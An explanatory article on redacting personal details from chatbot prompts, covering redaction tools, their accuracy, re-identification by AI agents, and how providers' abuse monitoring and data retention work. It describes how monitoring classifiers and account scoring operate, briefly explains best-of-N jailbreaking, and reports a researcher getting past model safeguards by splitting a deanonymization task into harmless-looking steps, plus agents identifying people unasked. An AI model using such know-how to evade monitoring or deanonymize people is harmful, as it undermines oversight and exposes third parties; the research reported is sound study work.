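# Removing personal details from chatbot prompts before sending, and its effect on providers' misuse monitoring

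## What changes when a prompt is redacted before it is sent?

Prompt redaction means removing or replacing personal details, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, in a message to an AI chatbot before the message leaves the user's device. Some people do this by hand, and programs that run in the web browser can now do it for them.

The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the prompt, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the company monitors what people submit in order to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. This is generally called abuse monitoring, and it includes both automated and human checks for use that breaks the provider's rules or the law. A flag marks a prompt, a conversation or a whole account that an automated check has picked out as possible misuse.

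Redaction removes some of the text these checks run on, so a tool that protects the user's privacy might also make it harder to catch a scammer or a stalker. Whether it does depends on which details the tool removes and what other information the provider has.

### One letter, there and back

Take a tenant with mould in the bedroom who wants help with a complaint. The people and places are fictional, and the request breaks no rule. The tenant types:

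> Write a firm but polite letter to my landlord, Martin Keele. The bedroom at Flat 3, 14 Carver Street has had black mould for two months and my daughter's asthma is getting worse. Martin Keele has ignored two messages. Ask him to ring me on 0113 496 0182 this week.

A redaction tool scans this text before it goes anywhere. One such tool is Rescriber, an extension for the Chrome browser that grew out of research at Northeastern University. According to the Chrome Web Store's *Rescriber* listing, it looks for names, e-mail and postal addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, passwords and the secret keys that programmers use to reach online services. The user replaces each item with a click. If the tool finds everything on its list, the provider receives this:

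> Write a firm but polite letter to my landlord, [NAME_1]. The bedroom at [ADDRESS_1] has had black mould for two months and my daughter's asthma is getting worse. [NAME_1] has ignored two messages. Ask him to ring me on [PHONE_1] this week.

Each label in brackets is a placeholder. The tool keeps a record on the tenant's device of which placeholder stands for which detail, and this record is the mapping table:

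| Placeholder | Original detail |
|---|---|
| [NAME_1] | Martin Keele |
| [ADDRESS_1] | Flat 3, 14 Carver Street |
| [PHONE_1] | 0113 496 0182 |

The landlord gets the same label both times. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to hide personal details in requests, follows this rule so that the model can still tell that two mentions concern one person. The model then writes its letter to [NAME_1] about [ADDRESS_1]. When the reply reaches the browser, the tool looks up each placeholder in the mapping table and puts the original back, so the tenant reads:

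> Dear Martin Keele, There has been black mould in the bedroom at Flat 3, 14 Carver Street for two months, and my daughter's asthma is getting worse. You have not replied to my two earlier messages. Please ring me on 0113 496 0182 this week to agree a date for the repair.

The provider's copy of the same letter still begins "Dear [NAME_1]".

The last step, restoring the original details in the answer, can fail. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that restores only placeholders that match an entry in its table, so any that the model rewords or drops stay unresolved. *LLM-Redactor* keeps its table in working memory, so if the program crashes, the table is lost and the answer can't be restored. Rescriber saves its table in the browser's storage, where the user can view, edit or delete it. In all these designs, the link between [NAME_1] and Martin Keele is held on the user's side, not the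 provider's.

The child's asthma stayed in the prompt. Rescriber's store listing has no category for health facts, so the extension would probably not highlight it. An earlier research version did look for health facts. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates that version with a student who asks how to handle a drinking party abroad with a friend who is allergic to alcohol. The tool highlights the friend's name, both women's ages and the allergy. The student replaces the name with a placeholder and lets the tool change "20 years old" to "young adults", but she keeps the allergy because the advice would be useless without it. A tenant who wants a landlord to take mould seriously would likely make the same choice about a child's asthma.

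Other tools remove and keep similar kinds of details. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) presents a filter from the National Design Studio, a US government design office. In one example, a woman asks for help finding affordable housing. Rampart removes her name and Social Security number but keeps her monthly income of $1,950, which the answer depends on. In a second example, it removes a street address but keeps the town and postcode.

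A redacted prompt can still contain personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, not just names and numbers. If a parent's prompt mentions their daughter's illness, that detail is personal data as long as somebody can work out whose daughter she is. A provider that knows the parent's account may well be able to do so.

Some tools leave no visible gap. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) replaces each detail with an invented one of the same type, and reports that the text then stays closer in meaning to the original than text with placeholders does. The provider might then receive a complaint to a "Robert Shaw" at some other address. A reviewer who reads [NAME_1] can tell that a name is missing, but would have no reason to doubt "Robert Shaw".

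The redaction tool on the tenant's device and the provider's misuse check are both detectors, and both may have processed the letter by now. Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well each one works. Recall is the share of true cases that a detector finds. If the tool had caught the landlord's name and the address but missed the phone number, its recall on the letter's three details would have been two thirds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. If a misuse check flagged five out of 1,000 ordinary complaints to landlords, its false-positive rate on them would be 0.5%. Redaction tools also produce false positives. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that takes the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

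### What the provider still knows

If the tenant is logged in to ChatGPT, OpenAI still has details about them even though the redacted text names nobody. Under its Europe policy, OpenAI collects the account holder's name, contact information, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also records the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser, device identifiers and the time of each request. OpenAI lists using IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse as an example of its security work. Details like these, which the provider holds separately from the text, are account identifiers. The names and numbers in the letter, whether the tenant's or someone else's, are prompt identifiers.

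Redaction removes prompt identifiers but leaves account identifiers in place. The provider usually still knows which account sent the prompt, but no longer knows whom the text is about.

Redaction mostly hides third parties from the provider, because the user's own details may already be in the account record. If the tenant's phone number is there, removing it from the letter hides little from OpenAI. Martin Keele's name is probably not in that record, unless the tenant mentioned him in an earlier chat without the tool. Prompts mention many people like him. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on how chatbots affect people other than the user, points out that the e-mails, messages and documents people supply can carry details about friends, colleagues and relatives. Yashwant and colleagues find the same pattern in workplace text, where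 a résumé lists referees, a support ticket names the agent, and case notes mention family members.

None of this matters to abuse monitoring when the request is for a letter about mould, but it could matter a good deal if the request were for help tracking a former partner's movements. The account record would lead to the person asking, but the name of the person at risk would stay on the asker's device. Numbered labels can't replace that name, because Rescriber maps them separately for each conversation, so [NAME_1] may be the landlord in one and a dentist in another. These points are inferred from what each record contains, not from measurements of any provider's monitoring.

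A provider can still identify a user who redacts every prompt if the account is tied to the user's real identity. According to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), the current industry norm is that users must often register with their real identities to get full use of a service. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* adds that, from July 2026, the company may ask users of its consumer plans to confirm their age or identity. For some of them, this means providing a government identity document and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

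### When the account reveals less

Some ways of using a chatbot give the provider weaker account identifiers, or none. People in many countries can use ChatGPT without logging in, though OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* lists Europe, apart from the UK, as an exception. OpenAI then has no name or payment record for them, but it still receives an IP address and browser details when they visit the website. It receives less through Apple's software. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, which covers iOS 18, states that the company does not receive IP addresses or store requests from people who have not connected an account.

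Intermediaries can have a similar effect. Duck.ai, a service that passes prompts on to several providers' models, strips users' IP addresses before forwarding them, according to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of data exposure on chatbot sites. Unlike redaction, this lets the provider read the whole text but hides who sent it. The text may still identify the sender. Pham and colleagues matched anonymous conversations to earlier ones from known users by similarity of content and style. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, they correctly re-identified at least one conversation for up to about 10% of known users, at a setting where they wrongly matched 10% of unknown users.

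The exception that probably covers the most text is the business customer, an organisation that uses the provider's model for its staff or inside its own product. If the tenant writes the letter in an advice app run by a housing charity, the charity, not the tenant, holds the account with the provider, so the provider may see only the charity. OpenAI's agreements with the customer cover such content; its consumer policy does not.

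Providers have built a partial remedy. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks businesses to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. It tells them to create the string by hashing the username or e-mail address, which converts it to a fixed code, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. Anthropic has a similar optional field and asks customers to keep names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers out of it. With the code, a provider can tell one user of the charity's app from another without learning who either is.

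OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it. For certain models, it warns that if the identifier is missing, suspicious cybersecurity activity may lead it to suspend the entire organisation instead of one user. If the charity's app sends no identifier and also redacts the prompt, the provider knows neither who wrote the letter nor whom it concerns, though the charity may know both.

### Who redacts, and why

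People mostly redact prompts because they cannot check what happens to their words afterwards. Groot and Coristine argue that outsiders cannot verify an AI company's privacy claims, and that a new software version might start logging sensitive text by accident. Jathanna worries about breaches, subpoenas and changes of policy. Prompts can also leak through the website itself, rather than the model. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and found that nine passed users' prompts word for word to third-party trackers, which are analytics and advertising services whose code runs on the page. Redaction should help there too, if the tracker's code reads the text after the details are replaced and not while the user is typing.

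The advice has reached the general public. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, tells people not to upload medical files without first redacting all personal information. It is less clear how many people follow this advice. Eleven of the twelve people Zhou and colleagues interviewed had already tried to withhold unnecessary information from ChatGPT, but the researchers had chosen people with privacy concerns. The Chrome Web Store listed four users for the Rescriber extension.

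For employers, the problem is staff who paste other people's data into prompts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on a survey of 6,500 people in seven countries in which 43% of AI users admitted sharing sensitive workplace information, including client data, with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. An employer that redacts prompts before they reach the provider doesn't have to depend on each person's judgement.

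Application developers redact prompts to limit the number of copies of personal details. Yashwant and colleagues, who work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, explain that a prompt goes to the provider, to the application's own logs and often to a separate system that stores prompts and answers for debugging. A company has to protect each copy and eventually delete it. If the software redacts the prompt before sending it, every copy contains placeholders instead of the personal details.

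Providers encourage redaction. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to detect and redact personal details, and the Rescriber extension runs on it. The release is some evidence that OpenAI does not see redaction as a serious obstacle to its own monitoring, though the company may have had other uses in mind.

Replacing names, addresses and numbers with placeholders, as in the tenant's letter, might make harmful prompts harder to detect, stop a provider from connecting related activity, or limit what an investigator can establish after something has gone wrong. Redaction also raises a question of privacy law. Under the principle of data minimisation, personal data must be limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a provider and a user may disagree about whether Martin Keele's name was necessary. Nobody appears to have published a direct test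 of how redaction affects monitoring, such as running the same abusive prompts through a provider's checks with and without it. The evidence has to come from related measurements and from what providers disclose about how their checks work.

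## How does redaction in the browser work, and what does it miss?

Each step in redacting the tenant's letter can go wrong, but the protection depends mostly on finding the personal details, because the provider receives any that the tool misses.

### Between the keyboard and the provider

Rescriber checks the message box when the user stops typing. In the research version, Zhou and colleagues instructed a language model to list every personal detail with its type. Replacements appeared in the box, so the user could read exactly what ChatGPT would receive.

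If a prompt mentions a 15-year-old and the year 2015, a simple find-and-replace could turn the year into "20[AGE_1]", so Rescriber replaces the longest details first. Names are harder to replace because people write them in several forms. In a pilot test, the extension hid a person's full name but missed the same name with a comma between its two parts. Zhou and colleagues then added a step that groups the variants of a name, but only to the version that used GPT-4o, a large model on OpenAI's servers. The version that ran on the user's own computer skipped the step because it took too long. That version might have missed "Mr Keele" if the tenant had written it further down the letter.

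The extension that Zhou and colleagues published works only on chatgpt.com, so it doesn't redact prompts that people type into ChatGPT's phone app or another provider's website.

*PromptGraph* hides even the type of each missing detail by using labels such as [P1] and keeping the type in the mapping table. Other designs need no table. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) encrypts a 16-digit card number into a different 16-digit number, which the user's device can turn back with a secret key. Because advice about a pension depends on age and salary, the tool instead adds a little random noise to these numbers, so a 50-year-old might become 52. *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model on the user's computer to reword the whole prompt so that it reads naturally without the details.

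### Rules, name recognition, language models and noise

The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which search for fixed formats such as an "@" between two strings or a row of 16 digits. They work well on e-mail addresses but badly on names, which have no fixed format. In the *PromptGraph* tests, pattern masking hid about 62% of the private content in a mix of medical questions, conversations and programming tasks.

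Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to identify names of people, places and organisations from the surrounding words. Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, combines it with pattern rules. Zhou and colleagues tested Presidio on 240 samples from a public data set. It found 68% of the personal details (its recall), and 69% of the items it flagged were personal details (its precision). Presidio can also miss identifiers that belong to no standard category. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital record number, "MRN 00-34-81-92", and a contact written as "j.holmes ext 74219".

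A developer can instruct a small language model to look for health problems or debts as well as names. On the same 240 samples, a version of Llama 3 small enough to run on a good laptop had a precision of 94% and a recall of 63%, so it raised far fewer false alarms than Presidio but missed slightly more. GPT-4o's recall was 88%, but using it means sending OpenAI the text that the user wants to hide. Zhou and colleagues included it to show what a much larger model could do. Llama 3 was also slow, taking an average of 3.4 seconds to check a prompt on a Mac with an M2 chip, compared with 0.7 seconds for Presidio.

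Batan Arachchige and colleagues do without detection. Their method goes through the prompt one character at a time and either keeps the character or swaps it for one of the other 93 printable characters. The probability of keeping it is

e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

where ε is a setting that the user can choose, and a lower ε means more noise. The chatbot repairs the text before it does the task. It can work out that "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" means "Please call a doctor", but a rare surname is much harder, because nothing else in the sentence points to the right spelling.

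For the model GPT-4o mini, the researchers recommend an ε of 5.5. At that setting, each character has about a 72% chance of staying unchanged, and a random six-character string has about a 14% chance (0.72⁶). The model restored 70% of the ordinary words in hospital records and 18% of the sensitive ones. With ε at 5, it restored 43% and 6%. A provider with a list of likely names, such as a hospital's patients, could probably recover more. The method scrambles odd record numbers that Presidio would miss, but it also adds noise to the rest of the prompt, including any words that a misuse check looks for.

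### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

Privacy Filter, the model inside the current Rescriber extension, is a token classifier: it labels each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of writing text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the model card, a technical description released with it in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Only 50 million of them are active for any one token, because each layer contains 128 small sub-networks and sends the token through four. This makes the model light enough to run in a browser or on a laptop.

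OpenAI trained the model to predict text, as chatbots are trained to do, then replaced its last layer with one that assigns labels. The model labels each token using the words on both sides of it. It looks for the same eight kinds of detail as Rescriber's store listing, with passwords and programmers' keys counted as one kind, called secrets. It counts usernames as names, IP addresses as web addresses, and bank card numbers as account numbers.

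Each kind of detail has four labels, for a token that begins the detail, continues it, ends it, or is the whole detail. One more label, for ordinary text, brings the total to 33. If the software splits "Martin Keele" into three tokens, the correct labels are "begins a name", "continues a name" and "ends a name". A final step compares whole sequences of labels and picks the most probable valid one, which rules out, for example, a name that ends without having begun. Users can adjust this step to catch more details, but this also produces more false alarms.

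The list is narrower than the one Zhou and colleagues gave their language models in 2024, which also covered employers, schools, nationality, religion and finances. Anyone who wants another category has to train the model further. OpenAI still called the release a preview in an August version of the card.

OpenAI tested the model on a large set of invented texts in six languages and on code containing real-looking passwords and keys. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either is low.

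| Test | Precision, by token | Recall, by token | F1, by token | F1, by whole detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented texts | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Invented texts, labels corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Passwords and keys in code | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 61.7% |

The corrected row leaves out about 10,000 items that Privacy Filter flagged but that had no label in the data set. Another OpenAI model classified them as real personal details, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 they checked.

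### What a recall of 98% means for one prompt

If a tool has a 98% chance of finding each personal detail, and misses are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of finding all ten details in a prompt. At least one detail would get through in about 18% of such prompts.

OpenAI's 98% is measured per token, however, and the calculation needs a figure per detail. A full postal address may take ten tokens and a first name only one, so a detector could miss a fair number of first names and still score high. OpenAI's results table doesn't give recall per detail, but it does give an F1 of 92.6%, which credits a detail only if the model marks exactly where it starts and ends. If recall per detail were also 92.6%, the tool would get at least one detail wrong in 54% of prompts containing ten. That probably overestimates leaks, because leaving "Flat" in front of [ADDRESS_1] counts as an error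 but reveals very little.

The misses are unlikely to be independent either. The model might miss several details in a prompt written in a language it handles badly, and none in a plain English letter. For the same average recall, fewer prompts would then leak details than if the misses were independent, but each of those prompts would leak more.

### Where the detectors do worse

Scores fall on text that is less like the main benchmark. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation on 32 data sets, reports an F1 of 0.86 on invented personal details, 0.60 on customer-support messages and 0.46 on medical and legal questions. The model still did much better than Presidio on all of these. It did best on regularly structured details, and its scores dropped most on non-Latin scripts. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026)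 reports an F1 of 0.59 for the same model on 100 short invented examples, where it most often missed addresses outside the English-speaking world.

On legal and medical text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports a recall of 64% to 67% for Privacy Filter and a precision of only 25% to 27%. Low precision in this field may partly reflect how test data is labelled. OpenAI notes that one widely used set of medical and legal questions labels only the writer's own details. A detector that also finds the name of the writer's sister gets a lower precision score on that set, even though hiding that name is much of the reason to redact.

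Ordinary chats contain few personal details, so false positives matter a good deal. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.25% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, Privacy Filter found 99.4% of the e-mail addresses in a separate test set. A competing detector from Nvidia found 61% to 71% of credit card numbers, depending on how the examples were labelled.

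The largest drop comes from missing context. OpenAI had its own models write about 3,500 short English examples, in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the detail, came after it or did not appear at all. Recall varied widely:

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| E-mail address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
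| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Password or key | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Postal address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

The phone number in the tenant's letter is easy to detect because it follows the words "ring me on". But people in chats often give short replies to questions. If ChatGPT asks which number the landlord should ring and the tenant types only the digits, the message has no other words to help the tool recognize them as a phone number. A password pasted on its own is hard to detect for the same reason, and exposing it can do more immediate damage than exposing a name.

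According to OpenAI's card, the model can also miss uncommon names, initials and new password formats, and it can hide public places by mistake. Its recall was 67% on numbers spelled out as words and 63% on details with odd spacing. On invented texts in 13 other languages, it ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. OpenAI recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text, and warned in its announcement that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

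### The Rescriber user study

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use such a tool. In online interviews, 12 ChatGPT users each tried two versions of Rescriber, one with GPT-4o and one with Llama 3, without knowing which was which. They each redacted a prompt of their own and a prompt for one of three invented tasks: answering an e-mail, analysing a table of data, or writing a thank-you letter to a therapist.

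In attempts that led to a satisfactory answer, participants hid or generalised an average of 8.0 details when the tool used GPT-4o and 4.1 when it used Llama 3. Yet they rated the two versions about equally. Both got a median of 5 out of 5 for reducing unnecessary disclosure, and the ratings did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, on any of the four questions. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that users are poor judges of what a detector has missed. One participant admitted having this difficulty, and another lost all trust in the tool after spotting a single miss.

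The participants may not have behaved as they would at home. Many kept their most private prompts out of the recorded interview, and the Llama version ran on a rented server instead of their own machines. In a separate trial, eight people installed that version on Macs with at least 16 GB of memory and found it usable. Nobody in either group tried the current extension, which has a different detector, so the study doesn't show how much Privacy Filter would have caught in their prompts.

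### What redaction does to the answer

For most tasks in the Rescriber study, redaction lowered the quality of answers only slightly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers to the original and redacted prompts on a scale where 3 meant equal quality and lower scores meant the answer to the original was better. Content scores averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 for e-mails, letters and the participants' own prompts, but 2.4 for data analysis, where GPT-4o struggled with a table full of placeholders. Some answers also contained new, unrequested blanks, such as [Your Full Name]. The averages exclude the 16% of attempts that failed to give a satisfactory answer, so they make redaction look somewhat better than it was.

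Users can't always predict which details are necessary for a good answer. One participant removed health information and expected worse advice, but got almost the same answer. Removing the salary from a pension question would presumably hurt the answer more.

Tools that keep a realistic value in the text do well on some tasks. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report translations nearly as good as those from the original text, and perfect accuracy when the model had to look up facts in supplied documents. In a study by Uzor and colleagues, 39 students and staff at a US university typed health questions containing made-up private details, which a tool then reworded. Most agreed that the tool had kept their meaning and removed the private details, but the researchers had no objective measure of what got through. The rewording added a few seconds to each answer.

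Hiding more context gives stronger protection but can remove information the model needs. *PromptGraph* looks for both a secret and the words that reveal it indirectly. With three chatbot models, it hid about 87% of the private content. A simulated attacker at the provider recovered the exact hidden value in about 5% of cases and worked out what kind of information it was in about 35%. When pattern rules did the redaction, those figures were 9% and 70%. In one test, switching off the search for indirect clues raised exact recoveries from 4.5% to 23.3%, but it also raised the score on programming tasks from 0.54 to 0.65. The published scores cover only sanitised prompts, so they don't show how much each method reduced quality compared with no redaction.

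### What remains after perfect redaction

Even if a tool removes every name, address and number from the tenant's letter, the text still describes two months of mould in a bedroom, a daughter with asthma and two unanswered messages. Martin Keele would recognise it at once, but a stranger probably wouldn't unless the tenant had told the same story on a local forum.

Re-identification usually works by matching facts in a text with facts published elsewhere. One fact may fit thousands of people, but a combination of facts fits far fewer. Three unrelated facts, each true of one person in a hundred, would together fit about one in a million. Writing style is another clue, and Pham and colleagues used it along with content to match anonymous chats to known users.

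This kind of matching used to take skill and patience, but AI agents, models that can search the web and follow up what they find, have made it much easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested agents on the Netflix Prize data, film ratings that Netflix published without names. When given the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. In another test, agents sometimes identified a person during a harmless task without being asked.

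Interviews are closer to chatbot prompts. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI tool asked professionals how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li, who also publishes the Rescriber extension, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists. Ordinary chatbots with web search linked six of the 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the task into steps that each looked harmless.

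Li, Wen and Li (2026) later tested redaction directly in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They ran the attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 that it linked to a specific person or a small group. They then redacted these with Presidio and other tools and had three AI models try the attack again. The table shows how many interviewees the models still identified and how much useful information about each person's background and views survived.

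| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| An earlier AI rewriting tool | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| The researchers' own tool, AURA | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |

AURA first uses a web search to find which facts in a text could identify its author, then rewrites only those passages. Presidio failed largely because it left the text almost intact, including the projects and career details that made an interview informative but could also be searched to identify the interviewee.

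These figures don't give the risk for a typical prompt. Li and colleagues picked the 53 interviews, about 4% of the total, because the attack worked on them. Scientists also have many papers and staff pages online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) has a similar bias, since its main test used 338 members of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. A short letter about mould contains much less to search for. In all of these tests, the agents were also looking for the person who had produced the data. A third party such as the landlord may be harder to find, because the prompt contains less about him.

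### Does redaction give false reassurance?

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue that redaction tools can mislead the people who rely on them. They reviewed 31 research papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half did not discuss the limits of their own method. They also looked at 11 tools that anyone can use. All were designed for general chatbot use rather than for a particular setting such as medicine or law, where different facts are sensitive.

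Ganesh and colleagues argue that imperfect redaction may not be better than none if it makes people careless. A detector with a recall of 63% misses 37% of the details, so a user who included nearly three times as many details because of the tool would expose as much as before. But they didn't measure whether people do this. The Rescriber study gives hints in both directions. Its users couldn't tell the better detector from the worse one, but several said that the highlights made them notice details they would otherwise have sent. Ganesh and colleagues do accept redaction for someone who wants help with casual e-mails and has little to hide.

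The case for redaction is stronger against a data breach than against a determined investigator. Uzor and colleagues, like Jathanna, worry about breaches and subpoenas, and also about dishonest employees. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that card and social security numbers are the most immediate danger, because a thief can use them without reading the rest of the prompt. A thief who steals a million redacted prompts can't take money using a placeholder like [ACCOUNT_1], and few thieves would research a million strangers one by one, though AI agents are making that easier. Neither team measured how much harm redaction prevents. Redaction would also protect the tenant less if the thief got the account records along with the prompts, since the records would show whose daughter has asthma.

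## How do providers look for misuse, and what do they keep?

The provider checks the tenant's letter for misuse in several ways, whether or not a tool has redacted it. The model may refuse the request. Automated classifiers check the exchange, other software scores the account's behaviour over time, and people review some of what the software flags. The provider can then warn or suspend the user, or report them to an outside body.

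Microsoft has published one of the clearest accounts of this sequence, for businesses that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Other providers describe parts of it. These documents show roughly which information each stage uses, but not how much each piece affects a decision.

### From refusal to suspension

The model makes the first check when it responds to a prompt. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses written principles and human feedback to train Claude to recognise harmful requests, even when users present them as role play. This check relies on the content of the conversation, so the model can decline to write a threatening letter even when the prompt doesn't identify the user.

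A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as harassment or fraud. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each look for specific kinds of violation, and several can run at once while the chat continues. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists and hash-matching alongside classifiers. Hash-matching turns an uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known child abuse images. Microsoft's classifiers check both the prompt and the answer and rate the severity of harmful content. If a tool has replaced personal details in the prompt with placeholders, the provider's copy of the answer contains placeholders too.

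One exchange can be ambiguous, so providers also look at what an account does over time. Microsoft's software scores how often a customer's text sets off the classifiers, how severe the content is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, raise the score. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's past violations and sends automatic warnings.

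A business customer's score may cover thousands of end users, so the optional safety identifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic are useful. Google added a similar label in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*.

Flags need a second look because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier flags 95% of abusive conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 abusive ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. These figures are invented, but any classifier for a rare kind of misuse has this problem.

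Microsoft normally gives a sample of the flagged text to another AI model for this second review. Its employees do the review when that model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. OpenAI reported that in 2024, manual review by trained staff typically identified the violations that could lead to people losing their accounts.

If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or keeps happening. OpenAI can warn users, limit or close their accounts, or stop them sharing content, and users can appeal. Providers also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes reports to the police. OpenAI says its reports may include information about the user and the child as well as the material.

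| Stage | Prompt text | Answer text | Account identifiers | Usage patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Yes | Earlier answers in the chat | Not normally | No |
| Automated classifiers | Yes | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Scoring over time | Through classifier results, sometimes directly | Through classifier results, sometimes directly | Yes | Yes |
| Review by AI or staff | Flagged text | Flagged text | Depends on the provider | Sometimes |
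| Warning, suspension or report | As evidence | As evidence | Yes | Past violations |

The two "not normally" entries are an inference. The companies describe these checks as working on text and images but don't rule out other inputs, and a chatbot with memory switched on may draw on details from earlier chats.

Redaction changes only the two text columns, but it could affect later stages. If a missing name stopped a classifier from flagging the text, the account's score would be lower too, and probably nobody would review the text.

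### What the providers store

Consumer chatbots keep conversations mainly so that users can go back to them. OpenAI and Anthropic store a chat until the user deletes it, then remove it from their systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

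Providers keep temporary chats for less time than regular ones. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and does the same with all chats if the user turns off the Keep Activity setting.

Many business customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts directly to the model. The provider often has no chat history to maintain for these customers, so monitoring is a main reason for storing their text. OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs by default, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar standard retention period for its API. Google logs prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and Microsoft stores text on Azure for human review but not for automated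 review.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged or reviewed ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm or obey the law |
| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
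| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Google: Gemini for consumers | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Google: cloud service | No monitoring log for most Google models | Up to 90 days |
| Microsoft: Azure | No copy from automated review | Kept for human review, with no stated period |

These periods apply to data kept for monitoring, and a business customer may have other copies. For example, some of OpenAI's API features store whole conversations until the customer deletes them. The Azure rules don't cover Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot.

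Providers may store prompts for longer if they are flagged. Anthropic normally deletes API prompts within 30 days, but it may keep a flagged one for two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could still have a record that its software classified a chat as harmful, but no text to check whether the classification was right. Google has also raised its limit for flagged cloud prompts to 90 days, from 30 in August 2025, according to an earlier version of its *Abuse monitoring*.

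Providers have also tightened the retention rules for their most capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for most customers whose agreements had ruled out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker makes small changes to a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the model's safeguards. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question on its own. Google logs everything for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, though some customers can get an exemption.

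### Who may read the stored text

For business customers, the providers mostly let human reviewers read only text that a system has flagged. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Microsoft's reviewers use secured computers to look up individual requests after a manager approves. For services in the European Economic Area, those reviewers are based there.

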